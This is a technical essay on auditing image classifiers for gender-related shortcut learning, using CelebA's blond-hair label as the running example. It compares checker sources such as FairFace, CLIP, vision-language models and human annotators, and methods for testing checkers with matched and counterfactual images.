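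Recent studies in other fields also found large overlaps between models' errors. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) trained ten kinds of model to classify the pixels of a hyperspectral image, which records many wavelengths of light at each point. Architecture strongly affected overall performance, but the overlap between two models' misclassified pixels still averaged 0.471, and 0.537 among the four strongest models, which came from four different families. In one run all ten models misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, and they misclassified 1,156 of these in all five runs. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) found 823 images of skin lesions that every model it tested got wrong. If each image had been equally likely to cause an error, there would have been between 0 and 3 such images.

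A shared shortcut is only one possible reason for such results. Almost all the pixels that the ten models misclassified belonged to two classes that are hard to tell apart by their spectra, and the skin-lesion paper points to images that are ambiguous even to dermatologists. Some blond men in CelebA are probably ambiguous too. The calculation for a false pass is the same whatever the cause.

A checker that differs from the target model only in architecture is therefore a weak safeguard. A transformer and a ResNet trained on CelebA's labels will probably share fewer errors than two ResNets would, but these results don't justify treating their errors as independent. Training the checker on different data should help more.

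### What the annotators contributed

A network also learns the annotators' habits. If they labeled dark blond hair as blond on women but not on men, a network that reproduced their labels perfectly would apply the same double standard. The test labels would contain it too, so the network would get a perfect score.

Something like this seems to have happened for several CelebA attributes. Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2021), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, looked through examples of 26 attributes. For six, including wavy and straight hair, they often disagreed with the labels and couldn't tell positive examples from negative ones. For another six, including Young and Attractive, the label appeared to depend on the person's perceived gender, and men labeled young looked much older than women labeled young. The other 14, including blond hair, seemed reasonably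 consistent and showed no such dependence. They judged this by eye and gave no error rates.

In *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, Park and He (2026) analysed the label Attractive across all 202,599 images. They grouped attributes that tend to occur together and assigned each image to the group it matched best. Among women, the estimated probability of the label was 74.7% for images that matched youth, make-up and jewellery, and 5.9% for those that matched grey hair, a double chin and facial hair. Among men, the figures were 28.4% and 9.9%. Few women fell into the second group, and the analysis cannot separate the annotators' standards from the selection of photographs.

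Ordinary labelling errors are common. *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) estimates that at least a third of the images have one or more wrong labels. Each image has forty labels, so independent errors at a rate of 1% per label would produce that figure. *MAAD-Face* (2020) reports human checks that found only 85% of the sampled labels correct, which suggests a higher error rate.

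*Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* gives the most detailed figures. Two people independently labelled 1,000 CelebA photographs and agreed at least 95% of the time on only 12 of the 40 attributes. They disagreed about eyeglasses in 3 photographs, gender in 23, blond hair in 101 and wavy hair in 299. The researchers also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in CelebA. The two copies had different labels for blond hair in 112 pairs (2.2%) and for wavy hair in 441 (8.7%).

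The paper estimated error rates only for the 12 consistent attributes, which don't include blond hair, and broke them down by label value rather than by gender. It therefore doesn't show whether annotators misjudged blond hair more often on men. The impression of Ramaswamy and colleagues suggests that annotators didn't, at least not noticeably.

Errors in the gender label could still matter because the group of blond men is so small. In the audit, 21 of 500 photographs labeled Male (4.2%) were judged to be mislabeled. At that rate, about 2,900 photographs of women in the training split would be labeled Male. If a quarter of those women were blond, roughly the same proportion as among women in general, they would make up about 700 of the 1,387 "blond men". This estimate rests on 21 errors and may well be too high, since the gender labels conflicted in only 12 of the duplicate pairs. But even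 a much lower error rate would leave a network with noticeably fewer real examples of blond men than the 1,387 labeled.

### Attention maps for blond hair and gender

The attention maps of Serianni and colleagues are the most direct evidence that networks judge blond hair partly by the face. The researchers trained 20 networks on CelebA photographs and drew a map, in the form of a coarse grid of values, for each attribute and image. Their score, Attention-IoU, compares two of these maps on a scale from 0 to 1. If M₁ and M₂ are the maps for two attributes on the same image, each scaled so that its values add up to 1, the score is

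Σ M₁M₂ / Σ ((M₁ + M₂)/2)²,

with both sums running over all cells of the grid. The score isn't a percentage of shared area. If one map is split evenly between cells A and B and the other between B and C, half of each map coincides, but the score is 0.25/0.375 = 0.67. The researchers averaged it over the test images.

They first tried the method on Waterbirds, where outlines of the birds are available. As the share of birds on their usual background rose from 50% to 100%, worst-group accuracy fell from 81% to 21%, and the overlap between the attention map and the bird's outline fell from 0.72 to 0.42. The score therefore followed a known shortcut well. On CelebA, Serianni and colleagues compared the map for each attribute with the map for Male:

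| Attribute | Strength of correlation with Male | Overlap with the map for Male |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing lipstick | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Moustache | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Blond hair | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Wavy hair | 0.37 | 0.65 |

Lipstick had the highest score of any attribute. The networks relied on the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth, in nearly the same proportions as for gender, whereas a network that looked for lipstick would concentrate on the mouth. For moustaches, the score was 0.94 on images not marked Male and between 0.82 and 0.84 on images marked Male. It looks as if the networks rule out a moustache when they detect a woman, and rely more on the upper lip when they detect a man.

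Black hair had the lowest score of any attribute, 0.63, so judging hair colour doesn't automatically produce a high score. The difference between blond and wavy hair may arise because the labels for wavy hair are less reliable, which would make its attention maps less reliable too. The networks did predict wavy hair much less well (a normalised average precision of 0.80, against 0.96 for blond hair).

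Attention maps record only location, so the maps for Eyeglasses and Male can overlap even if the networks use different features. Glasses sit on the eyes, and the eyes also help to identify gender. To test whether this explained the overlap, the researchers trained separate networks on people with and without glasses. For people with glasses, the map for Male shifted from the eyes to the mouth. They concluded that the score of 0.86 came from two sets of features in the same place. The difference between blond and wavy hair is harder to explain this way, since both labels describe hair and the extra attention in the map for blond hair fell around the eyes and nose.

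### Why balancing the labels may not be enough

Group counts don't seem to explain all of the overlap. If they did, weakening the correlation in the training data should reduce it. In Serianni and colleagues' resampling test, which kept the number of training images constant, this happened for wavy hair but not for blond hair. They summarised the results with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two quantities always rise together and near 0 if they are unrelated, and found 0.785 for wavy hair and 0.007 for blond hair.

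The unlabelled property that they suspect behind this result might be hair length or the amount of visible hair, since other researchers have reported hidden biases of that kind in CelebA. An invented example shows how such a property can survive rebalancing. Suppose a developer selects 100 photographs from each of the four groups, and that a lot of hair is visible on the following numbers of people:

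| | Blond | Not blond |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Men | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

Hair colour and gender are now independent, but the amount of visible hair is still a useful cue for "blond", because 70% of the blond people have a lot of it, compared with 30% of the others. Women are also more likely than men to have a lot of visible hair (60% compared with 40%), so a network that relies on this cue will recognise a larger share of the blond women than of the blond men. If the target model and the checker both learn from this balanced set, both can learn the cue, and an auditor who looks only at the group counts will not see the problem.

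Balancing still doubled recall among blond men in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, which is hard to reconcile with a τ of 0.007. Perhaps the networks stop using gender as a cue but keep looking at the same part of the face for another reason, which an attention map couldn't reveal. The resampling test stopped at a correlation of −0.1, so it doesn't show what happens at zero. On present evidence, label balancing removes part of the shortcut, but the labels don't show how much is left.

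### When the correlation does not take hold

Correlated labels don't always lead to shared features. The maps for wavy hair overlap much less with those for gender than the maps for moustaches or eyeglasses do, even though wavy hair is more strongly correlated with gender than eyeglasses are. There are also reasons to expect a classifier for blond hair to rely less on gender. The genuine feature is a colour, and colour was the cue that Scimeca and colleagues' networks adopted most readily. Delzer and Bender also argue that gender is a complex cue, because a network has to combine beards, hairstyle, make-up and the shapes of the chin and eyebrows to infer it. They therefore expected networks trained on blond hair to be less biased than those trained on their other datasets, where the shortcut was simpler, such as background brightness.

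At least one ordinarily trained network seems to have avoided most of the problem. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 94.1% on CelebA for a ViT-B/16 vision transformer before any correction, higher than the 91.0% of the best corrective method described earlier. The same type of network reached 89.3% on Waterbirds, compared with 52% in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*. Since both papers tested transformers, architecture alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

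The networks' earlier training may explain more of it. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found more shortcut learning in networks trained from scratch than in networks first trained on other images and then adapted. Earlier training would make the genuine feature easier to recognise, which reduces q in the formula above and therefore the network's tendency to learn the shortcut.

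A checker this accurate could distort the recall audit only slightly, even if it had learned from the same photographs as the target model. If the checker recognises 94.1% of blond men and has no false positives, then by the earlier formula a target model that truly recognises half of them can appear to recognise at most 53%. If the checker recognises only 41.1%, as Sagawa and colleagues' baseline does, a target model that misses the same men will appear to recognise every blond man.

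## Choosing where the checker's labels come from

A checker and a target model can share training images, their labels and an earlier network that both models started from. Both may also see the whole photograph, in which hair and face appear together. The label sources below are ordered by how much of this they share with a target model trained on CelebA, from nearly all to almost none. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, list labelling by pretrained tools such as CLIP, OpenAI's vision-language model, among the usual methods of automated audits.

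### Checkers that still learn from CelebA

Training a different architecture on the same photographs requires one more training run. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used two kinds of CelebA classifier in their study of image generators, one based on a ResNeXt and one on a Swin Transformer. A second architecture can expose mistakes peculiar to one kind of network. But it learns from the same group counts and the same annotators' labels, and the comparisons in the previous section suggest its errors will still overlap heavily with the target model's.

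The auditor can resample the data so that the checker trains on equal numbers from all four groups. This should remove the spurious correlation, according to *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021). Discarding images until every group matches the 1,387 blond men leaves 5,548 photographs, or 3.4% of the training split. Repeating the photographs of blond men keeps the other images, but the network then sees the same few men many times. Either way, photographs labelled as blond men rise from 0.9% to 25% of what the network sees, so any women wrongly labelled Male among them also have more influence on training.

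*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) reports that CelebA models trained on a balanced subsample still encoded gender, which balancing was meant to separate from the label, at every model size tested. A network can encode gender without using it to judge hair, so this finding shows only that the shortcut remains available. Balancing also changed other correlations, and the one between the target label and black hair grew most. The paper describes this change as harmless because black hair is only weakly correlated with gender.

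Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained network on CelebA instead of training one from scratch. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) gives the rule of thumb that pretraining helps with unfamiliar kinds of image but not with a bias in the fine-tuning data. A pretrained checker may therefore handle generated faces better and still learn from CelebA to associate blond hair with women. The vision transformer that recognised 94.1% of blond men may be an exception.

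The choice of fine-tuning data seems to matter more. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a very small, uniform dataset without the bias can produce a more robust model than a large, varied one with it. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) reports that biases from the earlier training can carry over into the fine-tuned network, but that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data counteract them. Another study had found that such biases persist, but the paper attributes this to the study freezing some of the network's layers. An auditor with a small set of carefully labelled, balanced photographs may therefore do better to fine-tune on those alone, updating every layer, than to add them to CelebA.

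### Classifiers trained on other faces

FairFace is both a collection of face photographs balanced by race, gender and age and a ResNet-34 classifier trained on them. The classifier does not depend on CelebA's images or annotators, and its creators have released it already trained. It predicts gender, age and race but not hair colour, so it can supply only half of the labels in the running example. It may also have learned to associate blond hair with women, if blond hair is more common among women than men in its training photographs.

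Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, tested FairFace and six other gender detectors against human labels. They used Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 to make 6,000 images, with 20 images per generator for each of 100 prompts that left gender open, such as "a photo of one real person who is a lawyer". Two annotators labelled the images independently and then discussed their disagreements. Their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The labels were 63.5% men, 24.0% women and 12.5% unclear. Unclear images included those with several people, nobody or no visible face.

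The researchers gave each generator a bias score. For each prompt, they divided the difference between the numbers of men and women by their sum, ignoring the sign, and then averaged over the prompts. A score of 1 means that every prompt produced only one gender. The human labels gave 0.752 for Stable Diffusion XL, 0.730 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 0.631 for Dreamlike. The detectors performed as follows:

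| Detector | Clear images kept | Unclear images removed | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women | Largest error in bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 0% | 97.5% | 90.2% | −8.8% |
| CLIP-Prob | 19.1% | 98.1% | 99.7% | 94.3% | +27.0% |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 66.2% | 45.1% | 96.5% | 37.4% | +13.8% |
| BLIP-2 | 63.7% | 38.3% | 98.8% | 88.3% | +5.9% |
| Face++ | 97.9% | 71.2% | 98.1% | 77.1% | −5.9% |
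| MiVOLO | 98.9% | 15.0% | 98.8% | 81.4% | −2.9% |
| FairFace | 98.4% | 71.6% | 98.7% | 88.3% | −5.6% |

The accuracies cover only the clear images that each detector kept. The last column gives each detector's error relative to the human-labelled score, for the generator it measured least accurately. CLIP-Prob and CLIP-Uncertain are versions of CLIP that try to leave out doubtful images, and BLIP-2 is a vision-language model that answers a question about the person. MiVOLO is a dedicated classifier like FairFace, and Face++ is a commercial service.

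CLIP-Prob, the detector with the highest accuracy, also produced the largest error, an overestimate of 26.95%. It scored Dreamlike at 0.801 instead of 0.631, which made Dreamlike look more biased than Stable Diffusion 3. CLIP-Prob keeps an image only if CLIP is at least 90% confident of the gender. This rule removed nearly all the unclear images, but also 80.9% of the clear ones. Part of the overestimate arose because only about three images per prompt remained, and with three images the score for a prompt can only be 1/3 or 1. For a prompt that yields men and women with equal probability, the expected score is 0.18 with 20 images and 0.50 with three.

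Plain CLIP has the opposite defect. It assigns a gender to every image, even one with nobody in it, and it understated the bias of all three generators. FairFace and Face++ first check for a face, and they removed over 70% of the unclear images and kept about 98% of the clear ones.

Mishandling unclear images affects which images are counted, and a face detector largely fixes it. A shared shortcut instead puts wrong labels on clear faces, so filtering out unclear images doesn't help. The table is also consistent with a shortcut, since every detector was less accurate on women than on men. If a detector treats a hard hat as a sign of a man, it will count female electricians as men and overstate the generator's bias. Accuracy figures for all women together can't show whether this happened.

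MiVOLO's overall scores were the closest to the human-labelled ones, but partly because its errors cancelled out. Its average error for a single Dreamlike prompt was 0.209 on a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), compared with 0.108 for FairFace. Lyu and colleagues then built a detector that removes images without a clear face or with several people and passes the rest to CLIP. Its bias scores were within 1.23% of the human-labelled ones. They designed the detector after studying the failures on the same 6,000 images, so it may do less well on new ones.

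### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model that never trained on CelebA's labels hasn't learned the dataset's group counts or its annotators' habits. Its labels still reflect what it learned from pictures and captions on the web, where blond hair may also be associated with women. The auditor has to supply the computing power and choose a model and the wording of the prompt.

Sarridis and colleagues made 26 comparisons in which only the size of the network changed. In 16 of them, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was lower for the larger network, so a larger model is not a safer choice. Training data made more difference than size. Average worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.6% for models trained on one unfiltered collection of web images to 86.2% for models trained on a large, carefully filtered one. Models trained on the data behind OpenAI's original CLIP averaged 70.6%.

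Models that answer questions in words can do better on blond men. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, asked Qwen2-VL, an openly available model, "Does the person in the image have blond hair?" for CelebA photographs. Its accuracy, judged by CelebA's labels, was:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 96.63% | 98.28% |
| Not blond | 81.70% | 74.84% |

Hosseini and colleagues do not consider the remaining gender gap very meaningful, because ordinarily trained classifiers often recognise fewer than half of the blond men and because CelebA's labels are noisy. They found the hair colour ambiguous even to humans in many cases where Qwen2-VL contradicted the label. The examples they print are photographs labelled blond that the model classified as not blond.

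Disagreements of that kind are rare, however. At the rates in the table, a set with the composition of CelebA's test split would contain about 50 of them, and about 3,800 images that the model classifies as blond but that are labeled not blond. Many of the 3,800 are probably borderline too, since human annotators disagreed with each other about blond hair in about 10% of CelebA photographs. But Qwen2-VL would disagree with the labels on 19% of the images, nearly twice that rate, so it seems to apply a broader definition of "blond" than CelebA's annotators did.

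This can ruin an audit despite the checker's excellent recall. In the same set, Qwen2-VL would mark about 1,553 men as blond, of whom only 174 have the label, and 4,895 women, of whom 2,437 have it. A target model that reproduced CelebA's labels perfectly would then have a measured recall of 11% for men and 50% for women. The audit would report a 39-point gap where there is none by CelebA's own labels. The checker's high recall does little to prevent this, because blond men are so rare in such photographs that its false positives outnumber them.

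Other models of this type are also less accurate on people who don't fit the correlation between gender and blond hair. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) tested twelve models, and eleven were less accurate on blond men and non-blond women than on blond women and non-blond men. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 92% to 87%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's fell from 92% to 82%. The paper pools blond men with non-blond women, so its figures don't show whether the models missed blond men or wrongly labeled women as blond. Qwen2-VL's results suggest that the second error may be more common.

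Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the problem, because many mentioned the person's gender but almost none gave it as a reason for the answer. Instructions may not help either. Hosseini and colleagues warned several models about the most misleading cue in a set of object-recognition tasks. Qwen2-VL was 6.2 points more accurate with the cue than without it before the warning, and the difference grew to 8.1 points afterward.

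The same paper traces part of the problem to the vision encoder, the component that turns an image into numbers for the language model. A simple classifier trained on the encoder's output alone relied on misleading cues about as much as Qwen2-VL did. Two chat models from different companies may therefore share errors if they use the same encoder.

### Measuring the colour of the hair

A program can measure hair colour, which is unusual among face attributes. A segmentation network first marks the pixels that belong to the hair. The program then discards very bright and very dark pixels, which are mostly highlights and shadows, and converts the rest to a scale that separates lightness from hue. It takes the median and compares it with a fixed threshold for "blond". Once the hair region is fixed, the shape of the face can't affect the result. The auditor can also report the distribution of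 measured colours for men and for women, which shows how many people are close to the threshold.

The method requires some engineering and a small set of human judgements to set the threshold. It is sensitive to lighting, so brown hair in evening sun may pass as blond and blond hair in a dim room may not. If men and women tend to appear in different lighting, the errors will differ by gender. Short hair and hats leave fewer pixels to measure, which probably affects men more. The segmentation network can also learn the dataset's shortcuts, because CelebAMask-HQ, a common training set for face segmentation, consists of CelebA photographs. But this would cause a mistake only if the network missed the hair or marked the wrong region, which an auditor can see by looking at the outlines.

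No comparable measurement exists for perceived gender. For hair, though, an auditor can also use segmentation with other checkers, by showing a vision-language model or an annotator only the segmented hair. This leaves the checker much less evidence of the person's gender, although hair length and style will still reveal some.

### Human annotators

People who label the audit images from scratch share no training data with the target model, but their own expectations about men and women, and the vagueness of the attribute, can still distort their labels. An annotator labels 500 photographs in an hour or two, so a set of 6,000 takes each annotator 12 to 24 hours. A careful audit needs at least two annotators.

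When an attribute is vague, two annotators may disagree about as often as if they had tossed coins. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, the two annotators disagreed about high cheekbones in 512 of 1,000 photographs and about pointy noses in 490. According to the paper, a sufficiently detailed definition should reduce such disagreements. For hair colour, the definition could be a chart of sample colours that annotators use for every photograph.

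Annotators who agree with each other may still define an attribute differently from the people who labelled the training data. Zhang and colleagues point out that the same two annotators agreed at least 95% of the time on beards and slightly open mouths, yet their labels for both differed greatly from CelebA's. An auditor who relabels images should therefore expect some disagreement with the target model that is unrelated to gender. Annotators also need an option for images they can't decide on, like the one Lyu and colleagues provided. Forcing them to answer yes or no on a borderline photograph can lead them to rely on what they expect of a man or a woman.

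### What agreement between checkers is worth

An auditor who can't afford human labels for everything may run several checkers and be reassured if they agree. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, did this for a method that varies the race and gender of the people in a generated group picture. Their results depend on FairFace's labels, so they first tested FairFace alongside a CLIP classifier and DeepFace, another face-analysis tool. They prompted two generators for groups in which everyone had the same race and gender, such as "a group of three Black women". They discarded pictures with the wrong number of faces, which left 1,832 face crops, and used the race and gender named in the prompt as the correct labels.

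| Classifier | Accuracy, race | Accuracy, gender |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 95.7% | 99.7% |
| CLIP | 95.3% | 99.9% |
| DeepFace | 87.7% | 92.7% |

Faces made this way are probably easier to label than those in the audit. A generator asked for Black women is likely to draw people who clearly look like Black women, whereas a prompt for a group of nurses leaves race and gender open. The steering method may also produce faces that lie between two categories. Lyu and colleagues' figures support this: when prompts did not name a gender, FairFace got the gender wrong in 4.2% of the clear images it kept, compared with 0.3% here, and CLIP in 4.6%, compared with 0.1%. The generators and cropping also differed, so the prompts may not explain the whole increase.

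The three classifiers also agreed closely with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, of 0.94 for both race and gender. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön treat this agreement as an independent check because different people built the tools. CLIP's independence is doubtful, because both generators use CLIP text encoders to encode the prompt, and the steering method shifts the output of those encoders. If CLIP associates "Indian man" with a narrow range of appearances, the generator may produce men who fit that range, and the CLIP classifier may recognise them as Indian for the same reason.

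The paper's human study is a better check because the raters' errors have a different source from the classifier's. In 88% to 90% of judgements, the raters found the steered pictures more diverse than those from each alternative. This supports the claim that diversity increased, but it doesn't confirm the exact figures.

For each attribute, an auditor can list the images, labels and pretrained networks the target model learned from, and rule out any checker that shares the images or labels. If there are only a few thousand images to label, people should label them. For larger sets, colour measurement or a vision-language model that sees only the hair can label hair colour, and a face detector followed by a classifier trained on other faces can label gender. An auditor who has only CelebA-trained checkers should choose one with high recall on blond men and few false positives, even if another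 has higher average accuracy.

A second checker adds evidence only if its errors have a different source from the first checker's. Suppose that 50 of 100 men are blond, and that two checkers each label 10 of those 50 "not blond" but label every non-blond man correctly. Either checker alone labels 60 men "not blond" and is wrong about 10 of them, or 17%. If their errors are independent, the checkers agree on "not blond" for about 52 men and are wrong about two of them, or 4%. If they mislabel the same 10 men, they agree on all 100, but 17% of their "not blond" labels are still wrong.

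## Testing the checker before relying on it

An auditor can test a checker in four ways, each taking more work than the one before. The first is to compare its answers with reference labels that don't come from the checker, and the second is to try it on pairs of faces that differ in one attribute. Third, the auditor can edit images along the checker's gradient to find out which features drive its output. Fourth, the auditor can do a trial run of the whole audit on target models trained to be biased. If the checker does badly on an early test, the auditor can replace it before spending time on the later ones.

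### Error rates in each group

The auditor runs the checker on images with reference labels and calculates its recall and false-positive rate separately for men and women. CelebA's test split has only 180 blond men, so the estimate of recall for them is imprecise. If the checker recognises 99 of them, its recall is 55%, with a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45 / 180), or 3.7 points, and a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 62%.

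That range matters because the checker's recall limits how much shared errors can inflate the target model's measured recall. If a target model truly recognises 30% of blond men, its measured recall can reach 48% at one end of the range and 63% at the other. Reducing the uncertainty to 3 points either way would take about 1,060 photographs of blond men. If blond men were as rare as in the test split, the auditor would have to look through about 45,000 photographs of men to find that many.

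Images that the checker learned from or found itself can't test it reliably. The training split contains 1,387 blond men, but a checker trained on them may have memorised them, as Sagawa and colleagues' network did. If the checker were used to search for more blond men, it would find only the ones it classifies correctly, so its recall would look perfect.

False positives are easier to measure, since the test split has 7,535 non-blond men. A false positive rate of 1% would have a margin of error of 0.2 points. But that rate would still add about 75 non-blond men to the 99 blond men the checker finds, so 43% of the men it marks as blond would not be blond.

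A test on a very small group may fail to detect even a large problem. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a result must be to count as evidence of bias in a group of a given size. A similar calculation works for recall. If a checker misses 10% of blond people overall, it would have to miss at least 3 of 5 blond men to show a significantly higher rate (at the 5% level, one-sided), but only 26 of 180. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted a 15-point gap in simulated data, and its method detected it in about 9% of runs with 5 people in the group and about 95% with 120. The paper recommends treating a group without a significant result as unresolved. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit procedure for clinical risk models, flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them, and warns that an underpowered estimate is not evidence that no disparity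 exists.

Reference labels taken from CelebA also need checking, because they can be wrong far more often for one value of an attribute than for the other. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* reports that 43.4% of the "bald" labels it audited were wrong, compared with 0.41% of the "not bald" labels. If 20 of the 180 "blond men" were not blond and the checker had correctly rejected all of them, its true recall would be 99/160, or 62%, instead of 55%. Two people can relabel the 180 photographs, but they should see the same crop as the checker. The paper suggests that some of CelebA's errors may have arisen because annotators saw a necklace or tie that the cropped face doesn't show. Long hair outside the crop could cause the same problem.

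The auditor should also run the target model on these photographs, since the checker's recall alone doesn't show whether the two networks miss the same people. Suppose the target model finds 74 of the 180 blond men. If the networks' errors were independent, the checker would recognise about 41 of those 74. If it recognises 70 of them, an audit based on its labels would count only the 99 men it recognises and put the target model's recall at 70/99, or 71%, when the true figure is 41%. An overlap this large makes the checker unsuitable for auditing this target model, though it might still work for another.

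These rates apply only to images like the ones tested. An auditor who wants to use the checker on generated faces also needs reference labels for a sample of those faces.

### Matched images

The checker may have low recall for blond men because of their faces, or because they have shorter hair than blond women or appear in different lighting. The auditor can't tell which from recall alone, and needs images that differ in only one respect.

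Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) built such images in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* to find out why gender classifiers make more errors on dark-skinned women. Earlier evidence came from the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of portraits balanced by gender and skin colour but not by hair length. It contains very few long-haired men and almost no light-skinned women with short hair, so a difference that seems to come from skin colour may come from hair length.

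The researchers used StyleGAN2, an image generator that turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a face. People rated the attributes of 5,000 generated faces, and the researchers fitted a linear model for each attribute to predict its rating from the latent vector. Each model gives the direction in which its attribute changes fastest. Starting from a random face, they moved along the directions for skin colour, hair length and gender to produce a grid of eight faces, one for each combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. They made 1,000 of these grids.

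Moving along n for hair length also changed gender, because the two directions were not at right angles. Balakrishnan and colleagues show that faces became more masculine as the hair got shorter. To prevent this, they replaced each direction with one at right angles to the n of every other attribute. A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let the direction for longer hair be (1, 0) and the direction for a more masculine face be (−0.6, 0.8). A step of length 1 towards shorter hair, (−1, 0), raises the masculinity score by 0.6. The corrected direction for longer hair is

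(1, 0) + 0.6 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, 0.48).

The dot product of (0.64, 0.48) with (−0.6, 0.8) is −0.384 + 0.384 = 0, so moving along this direction leaves the predicted gender unchanged. Each step still changes hair length by 0.64, and a proportionally longer step compensates for the smaller change.

The correction works only as well as the linear models do, so people had to check every image. Some faces that the researchers had meant to look like women looked like men to the annotators. For each face, five people rated each of eight properties, including how real the face looked, and these ratings replaced the intended attributes as reference labels. The researchers then removed faces that looked fake or were ambiguous in gender, skin colour or hair length. The project needed 520,000 annotations, including the ratings used to find the directions. Collecting them took about ten hours and cost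 about $6,200, at 1.2 cents each.

The researchers tested two gender classifiers, one trained on CelebA and the other on FairFace. On the parliamentary portraits, both made the most errors on dark-skinned women. On the matched faces, changing skin colour had no consistent effect, but the classifiers made more errors on women with short hair than on women with long hair. Facial hair, make-up and age also affected the results. Based on the portraits, a developer would add dark-skinned women to the training data, whereas the matched-face results suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races.

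To test a hair-colour checker in the same way, an auditor would vary gender and hold hair constant. Suppose annotators approve 400 pairs, each showing a man and a woman with the same blond hair, and the checker gives these answers:

| The checker's answer | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both blond | 230 |
| Only the woman blond | 130 |
| Only the man blond | 10 |
| Neither blond | 30 |

Recall is then 90% for women and 60% for men, a gap of 30 points with a margin of about 5. Since both people in a pair have the same hair, the checker must be using something besides hair. The auditor can also reverse the test by lightening the hair and seeing whether a gender checker's answer changes. The generator can produce as many blond men as the test requires, so a shortage of them is no longer a problem.

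Generators also have correlations of their own. When Balakrishnan and colleagues lengthened men's hair, the generator often added a beard. They think this is why the gender classifiers didn't make more errors on long-haired men, since the classifiers could use the beard to identify them as men. Changing dark-skinned men into women tended to add earrings, which the annotators had not been asked to rate. A generator that gives blond men softer faces would cause a similar problem in a hair-colour test, so annotators should rate more than the attributes under study.

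A classifier can take over part of the human work. In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan used a public classifier to label 100,000 generated faces and find the directions for race and gender, then had nine people judge each image or pair in the test. If the classifier has learned a shortcut, the directions will be poor, but the annotators can notice that in the images. Using human labels to find the directions and a classifier for the final check would not provide this safeguard.

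Auditors can also edit real photographs. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) describes two rounds of human review. One set of annotators discarded failed edits, and five other people then judged whether the sensitive attribute had changed while the rest of the face stayed the same. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) used software instead. Across 480 pairs, the average pixel difference was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it, and GPT-4o confirmed race and gender on a subset. However, pixel differences don't show what an edit changed, and GPT-4o could have shortcuts of its own. Still, edits confined to the face suit a hair-colour test well. If the auditor copies the original hair back into the edited photograph, any change in the checker's answer must come from the rest of the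 picture.

### Counterfactual alignment

Matched images test only the attributes the auditor thought to vary. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) describes a method that derives its image edits from the classifier itself, so it can reveal cues nobody suspected. The method requires the classifier's gradients, which a commercial service accessible only over the internet does not normally provide.

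The method uses an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder E that compresses an image x into a latent vector z₀ = E(x) and a decoder D that turns the vector back into an image. Let f_b be the classifier under examination, called the base classifier, with its output expressed as a probability. The edit, called latent shift, moves the vector in the direction that lowers this output fastest:

z_λ = z₀ − λ × ∂f_b(D(z₀))/∂z.

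A search increases λ until the output has fallen by 0.6 or begins to rise again. The decoded image D(z_λ) is the counterfactual, and the decoder keeps it a plausible face. When the researchers tried an older method that alters pixels directly, it covered the face with small swirls that changed the prediction without revealing the cue behind it.

A second classifier f₁ then scores the face before and after the edit:

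relative change = [f₁(D(z_λ)) − f₁(D(z₀))] / [f_b(D(z_λ)) − f_b(D(z₀))].

If the base classifier's output falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and the second classifier's falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the relative change is −0.3/−0.6 = 0.5. A value of 0 means the second output didn't move, and a negative value means it rose. Both parts of the formula use the decoded version of the original image, so defects the autoencoder adds to both images largely cancel out.

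To test a hair-colour checker, the auditor uses it as the base classifier and a gender classifier from another source as f₁. Lowering the output for "blond" should darken the hair and leave the face unchanged. If the jaw broadens or stubble appears and the output for "male" rises, the checker has been using the face. This test is more specific than Attention-IoU, which compares attention maps. Cohen and colleagues show that the maps for "big nose" and "pointy nose" highlight the same region, although the two classifiers respond to it in opposite ways.

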